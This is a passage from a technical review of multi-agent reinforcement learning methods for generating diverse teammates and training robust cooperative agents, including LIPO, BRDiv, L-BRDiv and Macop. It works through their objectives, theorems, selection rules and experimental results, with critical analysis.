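Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, build a population this way. Their method, LIPO, trains N pairs of policies at once. Pair A tries to maximise

J_SP(A) − λ × max_B J_XP(A, B)

where J_SP(A) is the return of the pair's two members with each other, J_XP(A, B) is the return when a member of A plays with a member of B, and the maximum runs over all the other pairs. The weight λ sets how much a high cross-play return costs. The first term keeps the pair competent, and the second pushes it away from the pair it currently works with best.

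In a large population, taking the maximum cross-play return reveals duplicates that an average would largely hide. If A duplicates one of seven other pairs and scores zero with the remaining six, its average cross-play return is only a seventh of its self-play return.

In the lever game from the first section, suppose nine pairs have already settled on the nine levers worth 1, one lever each. Under this objective, a tenth pair that copies one of them gets 1 − λ. If it takes the lever worth 0.9 instead, it gets 0.9, because none of the other pairs choose that lever. The 0.9 lever is therefore the better choice for any λ above 0.1. This fits what Charakorn and colleagues found in two small environments, a one-step matrix game and a game in which two points must meet at a landmark. LIPO found more of the possible solutions than the methods they compared it with, and it was also better at finding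 the suboptimal ones.

LIPO adds a further term because two behaviours can differ and still be fully compatible. Each policy receives a random number, and the term rewards behaviour from which a classifier can recover that number. In the landmark game, a population of four found all four landmarks with or without this term, but the routes to each landmark varied more with it. LIPO thus uses returns to vary the choice of landmark and a measure based on actions to vary the route.

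The Overcooked experiment used a kitchen with several possible dishes. One run with eight pairs produced these preferences:

| Preferred dish | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Tomato and carrot salad | 2 |
| Chopped lettuce | 2 |
| Chopped lettuce or chopped tomato | 1 |
| Chopped onion | 1 |
| Tomato and lettuce salad | 1 |
| Any single ingredient (lettuce, onion, tomato or carrot) | 1 |

The eight pairs had six different preferences, two of which appear twice, and each of the five pairs that prepare single ingredients overlaps with at least one other pair. The objective may have failed to separate the duplicates, or they may prepare the same dish in incompatible ways, for example by dividing the chopping and serving differently. We can't tell which from the name of the dish. Charakorn and colleagues report that ego agents trained with LIPO populations were more robust than those trained with populations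 from other methods.

*n-LIPO* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2025) extends the method to larger teams. Members of a team learn to be compatible with one another and incompatible with other teams. In battles from the video game StarCraft, where every team's goal is to win, the method found several distinct ways to do so.

In *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul also report a weakness in populations like LIPO's. They separate three properties of a population in the multi-recipe kitchen. Diversity is the entropy of the dishes that the whole population makes. Specialisation is high when each pair keeps to few dishes. Two pairs that each make onion and tomato dishes half the time are as diverse as one onion specialist and one tomato specialist, so diversity alone, like MEP's population entropy, cannot distinguish generalists from specialists. Overfitness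 is the failure rate of the pairs' members when they play with a reference agent representing an ideal all-rounder. Minimising cross-play produced diverse but overfit partners, and ego agents trained with overfit or unspecialised partners were less robust.

### Why incompatible teammates cannot be similar

LIPO rests on a theorem that incompatible policies cannot be similar. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone*, extend it to an ego agent that meets one teammate after another. They use it in Macop, a method that evolves teammates its ego agent cannot yet work with. The theorem needs a definition of similarity that does not depend on who the partner is. For a known teammate π and a new one π′, the dissimilarity is

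d = max over τ of |1 − ∏ₜ π′(aₜ) / π(aₜ)|

Here τ is a trajectory, aₜ is the teammate's action at step t, and each probability is conditional on what the teammate has observed so far. The product compares how likely each teammate is to make the same sequence of choices. The teammates are ε-similar if d is at most ε, for some ε between 0 and 1.

The proof takes three steps. Replacing π with π′ changes only the teammate's factors in the probability of a trajectory, so everything else cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

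P(τ | ego, π′) / P(τ | ego, π) = ∏ₜ π′(aₜ) / π(aₜ)

If the teammates are ε-similar, this ratio lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε for every trajectory. The next step is to multiply each trajectory's probability by its return G(τ), which preserves the inequalities as long as G(τ) is not negative. Summing over all trajectories then turns the probabilities into expected returns:

(1 − ε) × J(ego, π) ≤ J(ego, π′) ≤ (1 + ε) × J(ego, π)

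So an ego agent that works well with one teammate also works well with every similar one. Macop uses the contrapositive. If J(ego, π′) is less than (1 − ε) × J(ego, π), the two teammates are not ε-similar. For example, if the ego agent earns 100 with a known teammate and 60 with a new one, the two teammates cannot be ε-similar for any ε below 0.4.

This is useful because computing d would mean searching every possible trajectory for the largest difference, which is infeasible in all but very small games. Estimating a return takes only some test episodes. Yuan and colleagues can therefore look for teammates with which the ego agent gets a low return, and know that these differ from the teammates it already handles.

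### How much does the theorem guarantee?

The proof fails if returns can be negative. Suppose an episode with the known teammate ends in +10 or −9 with equal probability, for a mean of 0.5. A new teammate shifts each probability by a tenth of its value, to 0.55 and 0.45, so the two teammates are 0.1-similar. The mean rises to 5.5 − 4.05 = 1.45, above the theorem's upper limit of 0.55. Shifting the probabilities the other way lowers the mean to −0.45, below the lower limit of 0.45, so using the test would wrongly classify two similar teammates as different.

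Adding 9 to every return fixes the example. The outcomes become 19 and 0, with a mean of 9.5, and the downward shift lowers the mean to 8.55, a drop of the one tenth that the theorem allows. But each lost point is then a smaller share of the total, so the test detects fewer real differences. Some games in this field need this correction, including OvercookedV2, where mismatched agents can score below zero.

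Where the theorem holds, a low return shows that a teammate is different, but a teammate can also be different without lowering the return. For example, the teammates who reach landmark A by different routes are all compatible with an ego agent that goes there. Compatibility also depends on what the ego agent has learned. An ego agent that always goes to A is incompatible with a teammate who goes to B, while one that follows its partner is compatible with teammates who go to either landmark. This is mostly an advantage for training, because the test ignores differences that the ego agent can already handle.

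A more serious limit is that tiny differences are enough for two teammates to count as different. Suppose one teammate picks a certain action with probability 0.50 at every step and another picks it with probability 0.51, a difference an observer would hardly notice. In a 400-step episode in which that action comes up every time, the ratio of the two products is 1.02⁴⁰⁰, or about 2,750, so the teammates don't count as similar for any ε up to 1. By comparison, if the ego agent's return falls from 100 to 0, the theorem guarantees only that d is at least 1. The size of d is therefore a poor measure of how different two teammates are in practice. The drop in return is the useful information, because it shows that the ego agent cannot cope with the new teammate.

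That drop does not show why it cannot cope. A cook who stands in the only doorway all day is incompatible with everyone, and the theorem correctly classes that cook as different from any useful teammate. An objective that only minimised cross-play return would favour this cook over a competent one with an unfamiliar routine. LIPO and Macop guard against this by also rewarding a teammate's return with a compatible partner. A teammate can still work well with its own partner and sabotage the game for everyone else. Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that their objective gives agents an incentive to act against partners who behave differently. They say such agents may be unsuitable for playing with people, but expect an ego agent trained with them to learn to go along with its partner.

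### Comparing teammates through their best responses

Pairing two teammates directly would also mistake a shared role for a difference in conventions. Two cooks who only serve soup earn nothing together because both need a partner who fills the pot. Best-Response Diversity (BRDiv), the metric of Rahman and colleagues, avoids this by giving each teammate πᵢ its own partner ρᵢ, which learns to be the best response to πᵢ. BRDiv then measures how well ρᵢ does with another teammate πⱼ. The two serving cooks' partners are interchangeable, so the cooks do not count as different under BRDiv.

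With three teammates and three partners there are nine pairings. A shared network predicts the return of each, and together these predictions form a cross-play matrix. Its diagonal holds the returns of the intended pairs and the other entries hold the returns of mismatched ones. As Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, write it out, BRDiv maximises

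Σᵢ J(ρᵢ, πᵢ) + α × Σᵢ≠ⱼ [J(ρᵢ, πᵢ) − J(ρⱼ, πᵢ) + J(ρᵢ, πᵢ) − J(ρᵢ, πⱼ)]

The first difference in the brackets is what teammate πᵢ loses when it gets the wrong partner. The second compares what partner ρᵢ earns with its intended teammate and with another one. In the landmark game with a reward of 1, two teammates who both go to A score 2 however different their routes are, because every pairing of teammate and partner earns the same reward. If one goes to A and the other goes to B, they score 2 + 4α.

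The 2022 experiments compared BRDiv with methods that maximise differences in actions or trajectories, and with a version that trained each teammate separately with no diversity term. All the environments had several valid ways to coordinate. Ego agents trained with BRDiv's teammates earned higher returns with new, nearly optimal teammates. These new teammates did not include clumsy partners like FCP's half-trained checkpoints, whose variety may well be superficial by this definition. A population without superficial differences might lose some of the benefit that those checkpoints brought in Overcooked.

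### A convention that cross-play penalties can miss

BRDiv and LIPO assume that teammates with different conventions do badly with each other's partners. Often they still do fairly well. Rahman and colleagues show the consequences in a game called Weighted Cooperative Reaching, where two agents walk to the corners of a grid. Their joint reward depends on which corners they reach:

| | A | B | C | D |
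|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

An ego agent should learn all four corners. With a partner who always goes to C, it earns 8 by going there too and 6 by going to A or B. With a partner who chooses A or B with equal probability, it earns 6 by going to C and an average of 5 by going to A or B.

Now compare two possible populations of four teammates. One has a teammate for each corner, and the other has two for A and two for B. The four-corner population earns 10 + 10 + 8 + 8 = 36 with its intended partners. The duplicated one earns 40. The duplicates are perfectly compatible with each other, which should count against them, but their other mismatched pairings earn nothing. Over all twelve mismatched pairings, the four-corner population earns 48 and the duplicated one earns 40. The duplicated population therefore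 does better on both counts, and no positive weight can reverse the result:

| Objective | One teammate per corner | Two for A, two for B |
|---|---|---|
| BRDiv | 36 + 120α | 40 + 160α |
| LIPO, with a sum over mismatched pairs | 36 − 48α | 40 − 40α |
| LIPO, with only the highest cross-play return | 36 − 24λ | 40 − 40λ |

This settles the question for BRDiv but not for LIPO, because Rahman and colleagues sum the cross-play returns, whereas Charakorn and colleagues' published objective penalises only the highest one. The table's last row uses the published penalty. Each pair in the four-corner population is then penalised for a cross-play return of 6, and each duplicate for a return of 10, so the four-corner population scores higher once λ exceeds 0.25.

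Finding them may still be hard. LIPO trains each pair for its own benefit, and the pair that goes to C would gain by copying A when 10 − 10λ is greater than 8 − 6λ, or λ is below 0.5. In most of their games, Rahman and colleagues found that larger weights produced teammates who did badly even with their intended partners. They settled on 0.25 for LIPO in this game. A summed penalty may make teammates do even worse with their intended partners, because it grows with the population while the reward for competence stays the same.

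### Covering every best response

Rahman and colleagues propose a different target, the minimum coverage set. A coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best response to every possible teammate. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some teammate without a best response. In Weighted Cooperative Reaching, the minimum coverage set has four policies, one for each corner. An ego agent that can follow any policy in the set, and can tell which one its partner needs, could do as well as possible with any teammate. The number of possible teammates no longer matters much, since many of them share a best response.

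Listing every possible teammate is out of the question, so their algorithm, L-BRDiv, approximates the set with K pairs of teammates and partners. It maximises the total return of the intended pairs, subject to two conditions for all i ≠ j:

J(ρⱼ, πᵢ) + τ ≤ J(ρᵢ, πᵢ)

J(ρᵢ, πⱼ) + τ ≤ J(ρᵢ, πᵢ)

Here τ is a small positive margin, set to 0.5 in the corner game. The conditions require each teammate to do best with its own partner, and each partner to do best with its own teammate. The four-corner population satisfies both conditions, because 8 and 10 exceed the mismatched returns of 6 by more than 0.5. The duplicated population violates them, because the second teammate for A earns 10 with its own partner and 10 with the first teammate's partner.

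L-BRDiv enforces the conditions by giving each one its own weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. With four pairs, there are 24 of them. A weight rises while its condition is violated and falls once the condition holds. BRDiv and LIPO use one fixed weight for all pairs, which the researcher has to tune. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, all of L-BRDiv's weights eventually fell to zero, after which its objective no longer rewarded teammates for making mismatched partners do worse, whereas BRDiv and LIPO reward this throughout training.

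The experiments covered four games, with four training runs per method. In a repeated matrix game with three conventions, L-BRDiv found all three and the other methods found two. It was also the only method to find all four corners in Weighted Cooperative Reaching. In a Level-Based Foraging task with six possible orders for collecting three items, L-BRDiv found five orders in three runs and four in the fourth, more than either alternative. Ego agents trained with its teammates earned significantly more with unseen partners in these three games.

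The fourth game was plain Cooperative Reaching, where two agents earn 1 for arriving at the same corner and nothing otherwise. Agents with mismatched conventions therefore earn nothing, as BRDiv and LIPO assume, and all three methods found all four corners. BRDiv performed slightly better, though the confidence intervals overlapped. Some teammates from L-BRDiv and LIPO occasionally stepped away from their corner, and ego agents trained with them were less decisive about where to go.

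The test partners were simple scripts, many of which followed a single convention. In the foraging task, six of the eight scripts each followed one of the six orders, so the score depended heavily on how many orders the method had found. The ego agents also had more help than zero-shot coordination allows. Because they could not observe a partner's convention, Rahman and colleagues trained them with an algorithm that carries information about past rewards from one episode to the next.

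We can learn little about sabotage from the results, because Rahman and colleagues hid each agent's partner from its observations, so a teammate could not recognise a stranger and spoil the game. They do not want to rule out such teammates in general, because an ego agent may meet one after training.

The number of pairs, K, was another advantage. Rahman and colleagues set it to 3, 4, 4 and 6 in the four games, exactly the number of conventions in each. In a less tidy task, nobody knows that number in advance, and a K that is too low leaves some conventions out however well the algorithm works. Yuan and colleagues designed Macop to keep adding teammates until it finds no more that are incompatible with the ego agent.

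## How does Macop evolve teammates that its agent cannot yet work with?

Macop alternates between training teammates and training its ego agent. It first freezes the ego agent and trains a small population of teammates to do well with their own partners and badly with the ego agent. Then it trains the ego agent with those teammates. The next round starts with a more capable ego agent, so the teammates have to change to stay incompatible with it. The loop ends when a round no longer produces teammates that the ego agent handles badly. In games with more than two players, a teammate can be a group of agents, and the ego agent can also control several players.

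### Two forerunners: MAZE and ROMANCE

Macop comes from a research group at Nanjing University that had already developed two evolutionary training methods. One of them, MAZE, from *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution*, evolves helpful partners. It targets tasks in which the two players have different abilities, such as a kitchen where one cook can fetch onions and fill the pot but cannot carry dishes. MAZE therefore keeps a separate population for each role, one of five agents and one of five partners. In each generation, it pairs every agent with a randomly chosen partner and trains both on the game's reward plus a bonus, each for differing from the rest of its own population. The trained partners then enter an archive that holds up to 20.

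MAZE's archive represents each partner by the rewards it earns with each of the five agents. If a new partner's rewards are very close to those of a stored partner, MAZE keeps one of the two at random. To fill the next generation, it sorts the archive into five clusters and picks one good partner from each.

Tests of five versions of Macop, with four kinds of partner in four kitchens, show how much each component adds. The plain version, with fixed pairs, no bonus and no archive, had an average rank of 3.88. Adding only the bonus did not improve the rank, which was 3.94, because each agent still met a single partner. Random pairing alone improved the rank to 3.31, adding the bonus to random pairing improved it to 2.50, and the complete method reached 1.38.

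A more relevant comparison for Macop comes from MAZE, which tested four rules for pairing agents with partners. Pairing each agent with the partner it did worst with gave an average rank of 2.38, compared with 1.56 for random pairing (lower is better). Constant practice with the hardest available partner was therefore less useful than variety. However, all of MAZE's partners learn to cooperate, so none was deliberately difficult.

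Yuan, Zhang and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*. Their method, ROMANCE, evolves attackers that disrupt a team in StarCraft battles. A limited number of times per battle, an attacker can force one team member to take the action to which its own network assigns the lowest value. The attacker's reward is the negative of the team's reward. ROMANCE also keeps an archive of attackers. It tends to pick the most damaging ones, trains them further, and adds the resulting attackers to the archive if they differ enough from those already there.

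On one map with eight attacks per battle, the ROMANCE team won 81.6% of battles against newly evolved attackers. A team without adversarial training won 26.7%, and a team that had trained with a population of attackers but no archive won 64.1%. The test attackers came from separate runs of ROMANCE, which probably helped its team. Adversarial training did not lower the win rate in battles without attackers, where the ROMANCE team won 97.9% and the team without adversarial training won 92.8%.

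ROMANCE's attackers never have to do the task, and only the limit on attacks keeps a battle winnable. Macop combines ROMANCE's search for whatever the current team handles worst with MAZE's requirement that a partner be able to cooperate. It has no archive because the frozen ego agent serves much the same purpose. The ego agent has learned to work with the earlier teammates, so a new teammate that repeats an old convention will do well with it and not count as incompatible. This works only if the ego agent remembers what it has learned.

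### Training the offspring

The first population trains without any pressure to be incompatible, since the ego agent has not learned anything yet. From the second iteration on, Macop copies the n teammates of the previous population, where n is two in StarCraft and four in the other games. It keeps the originals as parents and trains the copies as offspring. Each offspring alternates between an episode with the frozen ego agent and an episode with a partner of its own, which learns alongside it. The offspring together maximise

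(1/n) Σᵢ J_SP(πᵢ) + α_div × JSD(π₁, …, πₙ) − α_incom × (1/n) Σᵢ J(ego, πᵢ)

J_SP(πᵢ) is the self-play return that teammate πᵢ earns with its best response. In practice, the partner that learns alongside the teammate is used as its best response. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the offspring's action probabilities, averaged over states. The last term penalises any return the offspring earn with the ego agent.

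Yuan and colleagues set both weights to 0.1, so incompatibility has little effect in this formula. If we ignore the diversity term, a completely incompatible convention scores higher than a completely compatible one only if its return is more than 90% as large. A larger weight would strengthen the pressure toward incompatibility, but Yuan and colleagues found that large weights impair the teammates' learning. Much of the pressure therefore has to come from selection.

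The incompatibility term compares each offspring with the ego agent, not with the other offspring. Only the diversity term separates teammates of the same generation. Because it compares their actions, two of them can still learn the same new convention.

To justify the diversity term, Yuan and colleagues prove that two teammates are dissimilar if their action probabilities differ by more than a certain amount after every possible history. But the term they maximise is an average, which can be high even if two teammates behave identically in many states. They describe using this average as a heuristic approximation, so the guarantee does not extend to the term Macop uses.

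The Macop paper calls the training of offspring "mutation", the usual term in evolutionary computing, but each offspring is a copy of one parent trained further with ordinary gradient-based reinforcement learning. The population shares 500,000 or more steps of this training. Macop makes no random changes to a parent's network and never combines two parents. It keeps only inheritance and selection from evolution. Offspring start from their parents' policies, parents and offspring compete for the same few places, and the survivors become the next parents.

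### Choosing the survivors

Selection puts parents and offspring together and removes half of them in two cuts. The first cut removes the teammates with the lowest self-play returns. The second removes those that earn the most with the frozen ego agent. With four parents and four offspring, each cut removes two. The returns in this example are invented:

| Teammate | Origin | Self-play return | Return with the ego agent | Outcome |
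|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | parent | 10 | 9 | removed by the second cut |
| B | parent | 9 | 8 | removed by the second cut |
| C | parent | 10 | 3 | survives |
| D | parent | 4 | 0 | removed by the first cut |
| E | offspring | 9 | 2 | survives |
| F | offspring | 8 | 7 | survives |
| G | offspring | 3 | 1 | removed by the first cut |
| H | offspring | 10 | 5 | survives |

Macop removes D and G first, although the ego agent does worse with them than with any other teammates. They earn little even with their own partners, so their low returns with the ego agent are weak evidence of what it still has to learn. Macop removes A and B next because the ego agent already works well with them.

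C is a parent, so the ego agent trained with it in the previous round, yet the ego agent still earns only 3 of a possible 10 with C. Either that training failed or the ego agent has since forgotten C's convention. Keeping C in selection gives the ego agent another chance to learn it.

Each cut removes a fixed number of teammates, however good or bad they are. F survives even though the ego agent already earns 7 of the 8 points available with it. Weak teammates can also survive. If C's self-play return were 5 instead of 10, the first cut would still remove D and G, and C would stay in the population.

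### When does the search stop?

Before the ego agent trains with the survivors, Macop checks whether they are still difficult enough. It divides the lowest return that the ego agent earns with any of them by their average self-play return:

stopping ratio = minᵢ J(ego, πᵢ) / [(1/n) Σᵢ J_SP(πᵢ)]

In the example, the ego agent's lowest return is 2, with E, and the average self-play return is (10 + 9 + 8 + 10)/4 = 9.25, so the ratio is about 0.22. Macop stops when the ratio reaches 0.5, so here it continues, and the ego agent trains with C, E, F and H one after another. Whatever the ratio, a run lasts at least three iterations in StarCraft and four in the other games, and at most ten.

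With a threshold of 0.5, Macop can stop when the ego agent gets only half of what each teammate can earn. For example, if all four survivors could earn 10 with their own partners and 5 with the ego agent, the ratio would be exactly 0.5 and Macop would stop.

The ratio can also be misleadingly low, because it compares one teammate's return with the average of all four. Suppose three survivors earn 10 with their own partners and 10 with the ego agent, and the fourth earns 4 with either. The ego agent cannot do any better with these teammates, but the ratio is 4/8.5, or 0.47, so the run continues.

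Yuan and colleagues chose the threshold by trying several values in a foraging task. Lower values ended the search before it had produced enough incompatible teammates. Higher values were hard to reach, and the researchers warn that the ego agent might then adapt too closely to particular teammates.

### The Predator-Prey run

Yuan and colleagues follow one run from start to finish in the game Predator-Prey. The predators chase three prey that move at random, and they score only when they reach the same one together, so the most important part of a convention is which prey to chase.

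The first iteration produced four teammate groups, three specialised in the first prey and one in the second. None caught the third, even though the diversity term was already active. The ego agent learned one response for the first prey and another for the second.

In the second iteration, a new teammate group learned to catch the third prey. The ego agent had no experience with that prey, so the new group was incompatible with the agent but could still score with its own partner. The method is meant to work this way, and here a single round of incompatibility training produced a behavior that the first population lacked.

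The run continued until the seventh iteration, when training could no longer produce teammates that were incompatible enough. By then Macop had accumulated 28 teammate groups, four per iteration, and ten output heads, the parts of the ego agent's network that store its different responses. The 28 may include some groups more than once, because a parent that survives selection also takes part in the next iteration.

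The stopping ratio had already passed the threshold at the second iteration, and only the four-iteration minimum kept the run going. Macop could have stopped from the fourth iteration on but continued until the seventh, so the ratio must have dropped below 0.5 again in between. Without the minimum, the run would have ended early, and the ego agent would have missed the teammates that caused those later failures. Some of these teammates may have followed old conventions that the agent had forgotten, or been poor players, since the ratio does not distinguish these cases from new conventions.

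### Has Macop covered the space of teammates?

A ratio above the threshold means that one limited search, starting from the current parents, did not find a teammate with which the ego agent earns less than about half of the average self-play return. Yuan and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the ego agent's training has covered the space of possible teammates, but the Predator-Prey run supports only the narrower interpretation, because the search at the second iteration found no such teammate and later searches did. Several failed searches in a row would be better evidence of coverage, especially if some of them started from untrained teammates.

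Starting from the parents may limit which conventions Macop can find. Gradient training changes a policy gradually and favours changes that soon raise its score. It could therefore miss a convention that requires a long series of unfamiliar actions before the first reward, however incompatible that convention would be with the agent.

Selection can also discard a new convention after the search has found it. In the corner game from the previous section, two agents earn 10 for meeting at A or B, 8 for meeting at C or D, and 6 if one goes to A or B and the other to C or D. Suppose the ego agent knows how to meet at A and B, and all four parents go to one of those corners. Two offspring do the same, and the other two switch to C and D. The two that switch have a self-play return of 8, while the other six agents have 10. The first cut removes only the two that switched. The survivors all earn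 10 with the ego agent, so the ratio is 1.

If all four offspring switch to C or D, two of them survive alongside two parents. The ego agent gets a return of 6 with the newcomers, the average self-play return is 9, and the ratio is 0.67. Macop would stop in both cases once it had completed its minimum number of iterations, without having taught the ego agent to meet anyone at C or D. Macop therefore works best when a game's conventions give about equal returns and mismatched partners score very little. Predator-Prey is such a game, because every prey gives the same reward and predators who chase different prey score nothing.

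The first cut also limits the coverage Macop can claim, because it removes the weakest players in each generation, including half-trained ones like the checkpoints that helped FCP so much in Overcooked. An unskilled human partner may therefore be unlike any teammate Macop produces, even if Macop has found every good way to do the task.

Three of Macop's designers later worked on a different way to find teammates. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Semantically Diverse Teammate Generation for Efficient Multi-agent Coordination*, have a language model describe a new behaviour and translate it into a reward function for training a teammate. They report that this produced behaviours that the methods they compared it with could not reach, which suggests that a search guided only by returns and differences in actions can miss whole kinds of behaviour.

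### Are the teammates really incompatible with one another?

To test this, Yuan and colleagues used a foraging task with one piece of food in each corner of a small grid. Two agents start near the centre and must collect the food together, so they have to agree on a corner. Macop's teammates earned noticeably less when paired with one another than with their own partners. In a population trained with another method, TrajeDi, almost every pairing earned as much as agents did with their own partners.

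This version of TrajeDi only adds a bonus for differences in actions to the self-play return. It leaves out the trajectory comparison and common best response of Lupu and colleagues' method, so its result is weak evidence about the original. The result does show that a bonus for different actions may achieve little on its own, as Rahman and colleagues warned.

Macop's training penalises teammates only for compatibility with the ego agent. The low returns between teammates are an indirect effect that arises because the ego agent has already learned the earlier conventions. This supports the idea that the ego agent can take the place of an archive.

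Yuan and colleagues also tested whether a larger population would do as well as one that Macop extends step by step. They trained ego agents with TrajeDi populations of 1 to 15 teammates in the foraging task and in a game where two agents have to occupy different landmarks. Scores rose with population size and then levelled off well below Macop's. One would expect this if most of the added teammates followed conventions already present in the population.

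Two features of the experiment favoured Macop. The test pool combined teammates from all the methods, including those that Macop's ego agent had trained with. Macop also trained for longer. In the standard settings, the rival methods trained the teammates for one million steps and the ego agent for another million, while a Macop run in these two games takes roughly 3.5 million steps even if it stops as early as the rules allow. The extra training may explain some of the remaining gap.

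### Which parts of the search matter?

Yuan and colleagues removed parts of the teammate training in the two-landmark game and in one StarCraft scenario. Removing either the incompatibility term or the diversity term made the ego agents do worse, and removing both caused a substantial drop. The lowest scores came from a version that kept both terms but lacked the safeguard against forgetting old teammates.

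These comparisons probably understate the importance of incompatibility, because they set a term's weight to zero while the offspring train, but selection still removes the teammates that do best with the ego agent. None of the comparisons removed selection, so they don't show how much evolution adds beyond repeated training against a frozen ego agent. The later *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) also alternates between two kinds of training, improving an ego agent and generating teammates that expose its weaknesses, with regret as the guide.

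In a harder version of Predator-Prey, with five prey that flee from the nearest predator, scores improved as the number of teammates per generation grew to four, but not beyond that. Four teammates cannot specialise in five different prey at once, but a later generation can specialise in prey that an earlier one left out, so a small population limits Macop less than it limits L-BRDiv.

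## How can one agent keep working with every teammate it has met?

Macop's search for incompatible teammates helps only if the ego agent can learn from each new teammate without losing what it learned from earlier ones. Ordinary training does not ensure this, because each step adjusts the neural network's weights to raise the return with the current teammate. Suppose an agent learns to meet one teammate at landmark A and then practises with another who always goes to B. Training changes the weights that sent it to A so that they send it to B, and the training objective does not penalize the change. This loss of earlier learning is usually called catastrophic forgetting.

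The order of practice also limits what the agent can learn. The two teammates look the same until they move, so the agent can't tell at first whether to head for A or B. If it trained with both in random order, it could learn to wait a moment and follow its teammate. If it trains with one and then the other, waiting never helps, because going straight to the current teammate's landmark works at least as well.

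Thomas, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-lingual agents through multi-headed neural networks*, studied forgetting in a communication game about images of handwritten digits. Groups of agents developed incompatible languages. When agents who spoke different languages met, they formed a new language and forgot their old ones. Agents could keep several languages when their networks had several output heads, which are separate final layers that all receive the same processed input.

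Macop's ego agent faces the same problem because it isn't allowed to practise with earlier teammates again during training. Yuan and colleagues justify this restriction by pointing to the computing and storage that a large population needs. Storage is hardly an obstacle in their games, because the networks are small and the Predator-Prey run produced only 28 teammate groups. Playing time is a bigger obstacle, because practising with every earlier teammate would make each round longer than the last.

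### One shared network, several heads

Macop splits the ego agent's network into a shared part and a set of heads. The shared part condenses what the agent has observed so far in the episode into 64 numbers. A head uses those numbers to estimate the value of each action.

When a new teammate arrives, Macop adds a new head and trains it together with the shared part. The older heads stay frozen, but that alone does not protect them. A frozen head learned to read the numbers that the shared part produced at the time. If the shared part changes, the same situation produces different numbers, and the head may pick a different action. Macop therefore penalises changes to the shared part. With m heads already in place, the ego agent maximises

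J(ego, π_new) − α × (1/m) Σᵢ ‖φ − φᵢ‖

Here φ stands for the weights of the shared part, φᵢ is a copy of them saved when head i was finished, and ‖φ − φᵢ‖ is the distance between the two. Yuan and colleagues set α to 10. In their tests, the agent forgot earlier teammates when α was much smaller and didn't learn new teammates well when it was much larger.

Freezing the shared part after training the first head would prevent forgetting altogether. But every later head would have to use features learned from a single teammate, and a head may be too small to make up for what those features leave out.

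After training, Macop decides whether the new head is worth keeping. It plays test episodes with the new teammate, using each head in turn, and compares average returns:

(R_new − R_best old) / R_best old ≥ λ

Yuan and colleagues use λ = 0, so the new head stays if it does at least as well as the best existing one. If the old heads score 4 and 7 with the teammate, Macop keeps a new head that scores 8 and discards one that scores 6.9. A higher λ would save storage and leave fewer heads to choose from later, but λ = 0 worked best in the foraging task with four pieces of food.

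The Predator-Prey run ended with ten heads for its 28 teammate groups, so for more than half of the groups, an existing head did better than the one just trained for them. Some of these groups probably chased a prey that an earlier head already handled. For others, the new head may have had too little training, because the ego agent gets only 150,000 steps with each group in this game.

### Finding the right head for a stranger

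An unseen partner comes without a label, so Macop's ego agent first tries out its heads over some complete episodes with the partner. It then uses the head with the highest average return for the test. Because the agent has practised with the partner before scoring starts, the test is few-shot rather than zero-shot. Yuan and colleagues call it few-shot in their closing remarks and suggest that future versions might recognise a partner from context instead.

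The number of trials per head matters, though the paper does not clearly state it. Suppose an agent has ten heads, one of which suits the partner and succeeds in 80% of episodes, while the other nine succeed in 20%. With one trial per head, and ties broken at random, the agent picks the right head only about 36% of the time. Ten trials per head raise that to nearly 99% but require 100 episodes with a new partner, which is easy in a simulation but impractical with a person.

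### How much better did Macop do?

Yuan and colleagues tested Macop in eight scenarios, two each from Level-Based Foraging, Predator-Prey, a landmark game and StarCraft. They trained every method with five random seeds and played 32 episodes for each pairing of ego agent and test partner. The scores are relative to fine-tuning, which trains one network on Macop's teammates in sequence and does nothing to prevent forgetting.

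| Method | Training of the ego agent | Average improvement over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Macop | Macop's teammates in sequence, several heads, trials choose the head | 60.44% |
| TrajeDi | A fixed population in random order | 42.26% |
| LIPO | A fixed population in random order | 36.27% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | A fixed population in random order | 25.82% |
| Single head | Macop's teammates in sequence, penalty but only one head | 8.92% |
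| Random head | Same as Macop, but chance picks the head | −0.25% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | TrajeDi's teammates in sequence | −18.82% |

(The eight scores printed for Fictitious Co-Play average to about 23%, so its entry may contain an error.)

The percentages exaggerate Macop's lead because they are relative to fine-tuning, a weak baseline. On the same scale, Macop averages 1.60 and TrajeDi 1.42, so Macop is about 13% higher. No method was significantly better than Macop in any scenario, though TrajeDi and Fictitious Co-Play scored slightly higher in a foraging task with one piece of food, and TrajeDi was ahead by 0.01 in one StarCraft scenario. Macop's clearest wins over TrajeDi came in the game with two landmarks (1.66 against 1.29) and the foraging task with four pieces of food (1.64 against 1.34). In these tasks, partners have to settle on how to divide the landmarks or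 on a common target.

The random-head result is the most informative in the table because this version has the same network and training as Macop and differs only in how it picks a head. Picking a head at random instead of through trials removes Macop's whole advantage over fine-tuning.

By contrast, the appendix mentions neither heads nor trial episodes for TrajeDi, LIPO or Fictitious Co-Play, so those agents probably had to play each test partner with one policy and no practice. Their training was also weaker in some respects than in the original papers. The Fictitious Co-Play population had six fully trained teammates and none of the half-trained checkpoints that had mattered much in Overcooked. LIPO penalised returns between randomly chosen teammates instead of the highest cross-play return.

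It is therefore hard to credit the result to Macop's evolved teammates. An ego agent with a single head that learned from those teammates in sequence did worse than agents trained with any of the three fixed populations. It would help separate the causes to train an agent with several heads on TrajeDi's population and give it the same trials, and to train a single policy on all of Macop's teammates in random order.

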